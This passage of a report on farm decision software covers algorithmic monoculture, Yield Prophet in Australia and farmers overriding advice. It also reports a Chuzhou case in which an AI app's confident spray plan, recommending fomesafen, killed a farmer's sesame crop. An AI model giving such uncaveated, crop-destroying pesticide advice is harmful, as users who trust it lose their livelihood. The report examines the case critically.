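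Several things made Colombia an easier case than Zimbabwe. The forecast was for one area, and the farmers heard it from their own organisation in workshops where they could ask questions. Only 170 farms were involved, so the farmers' decision to skip the season was unlikely to affect the price of rice. If every rice farmer in the country had followed the same advice, the price would have risen and they would have had no rice to sell.

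Colombia was also lucky. Ten years of data contain few droughts, so the prediction could easily have been wrong. If the rain had come, the same advice would have left 1,800 hectares empty for no reason, and people would now cite Colombia alongside Zimbabwe as a failure, though a single result is weak evidence for or against a forecasting method.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. The usual worry is a sudden shock that the algorithm handles badly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without such a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

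In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

A simplified example explains the result. One candidate is worth 10 and the many others are worth nothing. A firm's own assessment ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either is wrong, it ranks the good candidate far down the list. The table gives a firm's average result.

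| | The other firm uses its own list | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own list | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Algorithm | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and each gets 4.0, although each would have got 4.2 if both had used their own lists. If the first firm misses the good candidate, a second firm with the same list misses them too, while one with its own list still has a 60% chance of finding them.

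Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this trap, provided two conditions hold. Suppose π and σ are two independent lists of equal accuracy, and π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the first and second candidates on the list π. The first condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

When the two lists disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on that list, so the firm choosing second does better with a new list than with the one its competitor has used. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better when the first firm's list is less accurate.

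How much harm this does is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. In the example above, the loss is about 5%.

The theorem applies only partly to farming, because it depends on employers competing for the same candidates, and one farmer's use of a good nitrogen rate doesn't stop others from using it. It fits better where farmers compete for something limited, such as spare grazing land, hay or the chance to sell before prices fall. Both papers study hiring, so neither tests the theory on farms. A direct test would compare forecast errors among neighbouring farms that use the same software with errors among neighbours that use different software. Without that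 comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of shared weather for the effect of a shared algorithm.

### Platform concentration

The number of software suppliers affects the correlation ρ. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

H is also the chance that two randomly chosen farms use the same supplier. If errors have a correlation of a for farms with the same supplier and b for farms with different ones, the average correlation is

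ρ = a·H + b·(1 − H)

The table again uses 1,000 farms with a typical error of 20% and sets a to 0.5. In the last column, the suppliers' models differ but share an input such as a weather forecast, so b is 0.2.

| Invented market | H | Typical error of the average, separate inputs | Typical error of the average, shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1.00 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Four suppliers with 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% | 0.42 | 9.2% | 11.4% |
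| Four equal suppliers | 0.25 | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| Ten equal suppliers | 0.10 | 4.5% | 9.6% |

More competition reduces the shared error considerably if the suppliers are independent, but much less if they all use the same input. A regulator who counted only software companies would therefore underestimate the risk. Regulators should also measure the area of farmland instead of the number of farms, because precision farming is more common on large farms.

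The forecasters who met in Kadoma in 1997 replaced several competing forecasts with one because the disagreement confused people. The consensus forecast gave banks and farmers a clearer message, but it also meant that fewer of them heard any other forecast.

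## When farmers follow or overrule the advice: Yield Prophet in Australia and a chatbot in Chuzhou

A bad forecast sent to thousands of farms does most of its damage when farmers act on it. Farmers can override the system by rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends, but they can also override good advice. Australian grain growers have used a crop simulation called Yield Prophet since 2004, mostly as one source of advice among several. In July 2026, a farmer in the Chinese city of Chuzhou sprayed his sesame exactly as an AI app recommended and lost the crop.

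### How Yield Prophet works

Yield Prophet is a web service run by the Birchip Cropping Group, a farmers' research group in Victoria. It started as a simplified version of APSIM, a process-based crop model from CSIRO and two Queensland partners, according to The Land's *Issues facing growers*. CSIRO explains that the grower supplies soil tests, rainfall and a record of how they have managed the crop, and the model simulates the crop in that paddock.

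For the rest of the season the service uses weather from past years, as Maize-N does. In simplified form, for each past season j it calculates

yieldⱼ = APSIM(soil, weather so far this year, rest of season j)

A hundred past seasons give a hundred possible yields, which the service sorts from worst to best. The table shows part of a wheat forecast from Hart Field Site's *HART BEAT 68* (2025) for Hart, a research site in South Australia. The crop already had 261 kg of nitrogen per hectare from the soil and from fertiliser at sowing.

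| How the season finishes | Yield with present nitrogen (tonnes per hectare) | Yield if only water is limiting | Extra nitrogen needed (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driest on record | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Middle of the record | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Decile 9 (wetter than about nine in ten) | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Wettest on record | 5.7 | 6.1 | 16 |

In August 2025, more fertiliser would have raised the yield only if the season finished very wet. Since the previous report, the middle yield forecast had risen by 1.0 tonne and the driest-case forecast by 1.6 tonnes, from 0.7 to 2.3.

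A grower therefore has to judge a decision by the information available when they made it. Hart Field Site's *HART BEAT 67* (2025) says that a grower can know in July whether a nitrogen decision is wise, but has to wait until harvest to learn whether it was lucky. Likewise, a grower who overrode the table, added 40 kg and then had the wettest finish on record would have been right by luck.

Some overrides are better justified. Hart Field Site's *HART BEAT 73* (2026) states that APSIM leaves out weeds, pests, diseases, herbicide damage and extreme events such as floods, and tells growers to combine the results with what they know of their own paddock and district. A grower who lowers the forecast after finding rust on the leaves is accounting for a cause of loss that the model omits. French forecasters needed this kind of correction in 2016.

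### Why growers used it, and why some stopped

Early farm models were meant to replace the manager's judgement by calculating the best action. Managers ignored them for thirty years, according to *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management* by McCown, Hochman and Carberry. From the 1970s, developers instead offered software to help managers decide. Hochman, van Rees and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* that most Australian farmers and their advisers avoided that too.

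Hochman and colleagues built Yield Prophet around two findings about managers. Managers "satisfice", which means they stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. They also keep revising their plans, so they need to see how past decisions are turning out. Yield Prophet lets them follow a simulated copy of their crop through the season and compare alternatives, without prescribing one.

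Yield Prophet grew out of an earlier programme, FARMSCAPE, in which scientists worked closely with farmers, at a cost that nobody could sustain. *Farmers use intuition to reinvent analytic decision support* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with FARMSCAPE participants over many years. It reports that farmers who normally relied on intuition came to value the simulations when the researchers used the farmers' own soil and weather data. These farmers then wanted accurate measurements of soil water and made their own new rules for planting crops. They departed from what developers of such tools had expected mainly by using the model to learn and then deciding without it.

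*Understanding farmer decision making and adoption behaviour* (Long, 2013) describes the same pattern for farm decision tools in general. Long, a farm consultant who had co-written the Yield Prophet paper, surveyed 27 consultants in South Australia and Victoria in 2010. They used the tools mainly to learn about a topic, and stopped once they had learned enough. They passed on what they had learned to farmers in conversation. Some thought it didn't matter if farmers never opened the software, and a typical comment was that running it was the adviser's job. When asked how they made decisions without such tools, the consultants mentioned intuition most often.

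A fall in subscriptions can therefore mean that a tool has worked. But a rule of thumb learned from a simulation depends on the same past seasons as the simulation, and it doesn't change when the developers add new weather data or correct the model. Suppose a grower learns from the model to sow after 25 mm of rain in late April. If springs later become hotter, the model's answer may change while the grower's rule stays the same. Yield Prophet has some protection against this because it also reports how much water is in the soil this year, which a rule of thumb can't do.

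Limited evidence suggests that using Yield Prophet increases profits. Western Australia's Department of Agriculture and Food, which set up 120 Yield Prophet sites with consultants and grower groups, cited a review that found the service could improve profits where growers had built it into the farm business. These growers may also be better managers in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from the software.

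### A year of good answers in Chuzhou

The earliest dated report of the Chinese case is *AI瞎支招大爷150亩芝麻全枯萎* (2026), which 闪电新闻 (Lightning News) published on 1 August, three weeks after the spraying. The report was probably not the original source, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists two reports that refer to Litchi News, a Chinese outlet the farmer had asked for help.

The fullest early account is the Guiyang Evening News (贵阳晚报) article *67岁男子误信AI喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜之间全枯萎，日常安排几乎事事请教AI* (2026). The farmer, a 67-year-old surnamed Wu, had used the app for more than a year. He doubted it at first, but its answers seemed thorough, and he came to consult it about nearly everything, including when to do farm work and which fertiliser and sprays to use.

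On 10 July he asked about weeds and pests in his 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres) of sesame. The app produced a complete drone-spraying plan with two insecticides and two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen. The day after he sprayed, the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

Haloxyfop kills grasses, and fomesafen kills broad-leaved weeds. Soybeans tolerate fomesafen, so the mixture would have made sense in a soybean field, but sesame is a broad-leaved plant. Local farm technicians said fomesafen can be used near some other crops if the operator aims it at the weeds, but that spraying it over the whole field was bound to kill the sesame. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports a loss of 150,000 yuan, or 15,000 yuan per hectare.

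When Wu complained to the app, it named fomesafen as the cause, so the same software could give a correct answer, at least after he had reported the outcome. If Wu had asked beforehand whether each chemical was safe on sesame, he might have got a warning, though the app could also have repeated its mistake.

Wu had not noticed the small print on the page, which warned that AI output may contain errors and told users to check it. He said he would not have sprayed if the answer had included a single word of caution, according to 安徽视讯's *ai支招除草致150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). Anhui also has a public farm advice line, 12316, whose staff answer questions about pesticides, as 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) reminded the province's farmers.

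Fomesafen kills sesame in any weather, so this was not a climate failure. It is also a single incident, and the evidence for it is one farmer's account, his chat record and the technicians' inspection. One report names an app, but the AI Incident Database treats the product as unconfirmed. Retellings have also added errors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation that rendered fomesafen as "flusulfasulfaether", a chemical that does not exist.

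The case does show how past success can build more trust than it justifies. Suppose Wu had asked 300 questions without getting one disastrous answer. If 1% of answers were disastrous, he would still have had about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰), so the run cannot rule out a 1% rate of disastrous answers. Most of those questions were probably also less risky than this one, since a wrong fertiliser date only reduces the yield, while a wrong herbicide can destroy the whole crop. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss from following the spray plan unchecked was 1,500 yuan, far more than the cost of a phone call.

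### Whether following the advice pays

In the best farm experiment on this question, advice helped. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) gave a random selection of 13,675 rice farmers in five districts of an eastern Indian state access to a phone-based advisory service. Farmers with access learned more and adopted more of the recommended practices. Their yields rose modestly, and they were much less likely to lose a crop. The benefit was concentrated in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather.

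That last result suggests that advice can be most valuable in a bad season, when a farmer might be tempted to abandon it. But two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, which provides such services, and the main results come from farmers' survey responses. The trial also measured the effect of having access to advice, so it can't show whether farmers who rejected a particular message were right to do so.

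A contest in Nebraska compared AI decisions with those of experienced farmers. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln gave its AI system data on soil, weather and past performance and let it manage a plot through the whole season. The plot finished in the top third of entries and yielded significantly more than the average farmer-managed plot. An average farmer in that contest might have had higher yields by following the AI than by overruling it, though this was only one plot in one contest.

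Rain or a broken machine can also prevent farmers from planting on the recommended day (Fertilizer Daily, 2026). Counting such cases as overrides would overstate how often farmers disagree with their software.

Laboratory experiments help explain when people do disagree. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In a later study, more people accepted an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. Wu, by contrast, had seen a long run without visible mistakes. None of these experiments involved farming, but together with the Chuzhou case they suggest that people's trust depends on the errors they happen to have seen.

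### Whether overrides improve results

Few records show what a tool advised, what the farmer did instead and what each choice would have earned. The last is the hardest to get, because each harvest shows the result of only one choice. A farmer can estimate the difference by following the tool on one strip and their own judgement on the next, then comparing the yields.

The clearest documented overrides come from organisations. Malawi's officials and Colombia's rice federation both gained by departing from a model's result. The MARS analysts' record is mixed. They sometimes improved a forecast by entering their own number, but mostly did not enter one for France in 2016, when it would have helped most. People remember successful overrides better than failed ones, so a list like this makes overrides look more reliable than they are.

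Business forecasting has better records. In 2009, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Large manual adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. This is probably because people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a planned promotion, and small ones because they feel they should do something. A farmer who has seen disease in the field is in a similar position to a manager who knows about a promotion.

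How much a grower's judgment can add to the advice also depends on the tool's error. GroundCover, a magazine for Australian grain growers, reports an error of about 50 kg per hectare for existing process-based nitrogen tools and about 15 kg for a new machine-learning model. The Hart table implies 40 kg of nitrogen per tonne of wheat, so an error of 50 kg is enough nitrogen for 1.25 tonnes.

Suppose a grower's own estimate has a typical error of 60 kg. Replacing the tool's number with it makes the result slightly worse on average, but a weighted average of the two can beat both. If the errors have standard deviations s (tool) and g (grower) and a correlation of ρ, the best weighted average has an error of

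√[ s²g²(1 − ρ²) / (s² + g² − 2ρsg) ]

| Tool's error (kg) | Grower's error (kg) | Correlation | Error of the best average (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0 | 38 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.6 | 48 |
| 15 | 60 | 0 | 15 |

With the older tool, adding the grower's independent opinion removes nearly a quarter of the error. The grower's opinion removes almost none of it if the grower tends to be wrong in the same years as the tool, or if the tool is already much more accurate than the grower. The 15 kg figure may not hold in weather unlike that in the data behind it, and in such a season the grower's opinion could again help more.

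### Experience from the same climate

A farmer's experience and a model's data both come from past weather. Local knowledge can reveal a wrong soil type, a flooded corner of the field or a maize variety that the model has misidentified. It is much less useful for judging how a crop will respond to heat beyond anything in the farmer's experience or the model's data.

Between these extremes, a farmer's memory has the advantage of being recent. Suppose the chance of a very dry finish to the season was 10% for 80 years and has been 20% for the past 20. A tool that weights all 100 seasons equally will put the chance at about 12%. A grower who has farmed for the past 20 years will have seen four such seasons on average, which gives the correct 20%, but could easily have seen two or six, which would give 10% or 30%.

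| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seasons of records | 12% | 8.6 |
| 20 years of farming | 20% | 8.9 |
| Average of the two | 16% | 6.8 |

The tool's estimates are consistently too low, while the grower's are right on average but unreliable. Their errors are about the same size, and the average of the two estimates is more accurate than either. This assumes the grower remembers all 20 years equally well. Long lists a "recency effect" among the common biases of farmers and advisers, who remember last year's yields but struggle to recall the year before. A grower who relies on only the last five seasons has a typical error of 18 points.

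Long argues that farmers under financial or personal pressure fall back on what they have always done and may ignore even well-supported advice. Drought puts farmers under this pressure, so they may be least open to new recommendations when their usual practices are least suited to the conditions.

### Four ways to leave room for an override

Designers can give farmers control at different points.

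| Design | Example | What a farmer needs to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Yield Prophet, India's monsoon messages | Time, and another source of information |
| Approval before action | A spray plan or fertiliser map that the farmer loads into a machine | Enough knowledge to recognise a bad plan |
| Remote stop | A driverless tractor with a phone app | A view of the work and a quick reaction |
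| Refusal outside its range | A pesticide adviser that rejects unsuitable products | Somewhere else to ask |

Approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving has no independent information. Wu could have stopped the spraying at any point before the drone took off, but he had no reason to doubt the plan. A better approval step would have shown him which crops each chemical was approved for and had him confirm that sesame was on the list.

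A remote stop works only if the supervisor reacts quickly. A driverless sprayer with a 30-metre boom moving at 20 km/h covers about a hectare a minute. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the machine has sprayed 10 hectares, the size of Wu's field. A problem with herbicide may not even be visible until the next day.

Machines can stop themselves, but mainly for physical dangers. John Deere's driverless tractor, presented in 2022, uses six pairs of cameras and a neural network to detect obstacles, and it stops when it finds one. It also checks its position against the field boundary, and the farmer can follow the work on a phone. According to DJI's manuals, its Agras spraying drones fly back to their starting point if they lose the radio link. This requires good satellite positioning, which a solar storm like that of May 2024 could disrupt. These safeguards check where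 the machine is and what is in front of it, but not whether it is applying the right chemical.

Software that declines to answer could have helped in Chuzhou. Six weeks before Wu sprayed, Nanjing Agricultural University launched Green Shield, an open-source language model for crop protection with built-in regulatory safeguards, according to AgroSpectrum Asia's *China bets on open-source AI to solve agriculture’s pest and pesticide crisis* (2026). The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the project leader, Dong Shameng, said at the launch that general-purpose models often answered plant protection questions inaccurately and sometimes gave risky pesticide advice. Dong was promoting an alternative, but the sesame case fits the warning. The simplest safeguard is a list of the chemicals approved for each crop, which does not require AI.

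It is harder to decide when software should refuse to advise because of the weather. No official list shows which seasons a yield model can handle, and automatic checks for unfamiliar weather are unreliable. Refusing also passes the decision back to a farmer who may never have seen such weather. Software that refuses could still report the information it has, such as the water now in the soil, and name someone to call.

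### Who bears the loss

In practice the farmer usually bears the loss first. Yield Prophet's notice describes the service as a guide that does not generate recommendations or advice, which leaves the decision with the grower. The company behind Wu's app said it had no knowledge base of its own and assembled answers from public online information. The company recorded his loss and promised to look into the sources, but early reports mention no compensation.

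Machinery law is more specific, because a driverless machine can injure people. In the EU, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies to new farm robots. It requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control or a regular confirmation signal does not arrive in time. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and deals with autonomous machines directly. If a machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to stop and restart it remotely and must receive alerts about dangerous situations. The machine must not run while this supervision is switched off. Tractors are mostly covered by separate EU vehicle-approval rules.

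California is stricter. As of 2025, its workplace safety code required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment whenever it moved under its own power, with a narrow exception for some slow machines. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor to allow driverless operation.

Neither set of rules covers the quality of a planting or spraying decision. The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer, because it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A bystander injured by a defective farm robot could claim under the directive, but it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, which would normally include a commercial crop. A farmer in Wu's position would have to rely on a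 contract or on national negligence law, and a court might ask whether he should have read the small print.
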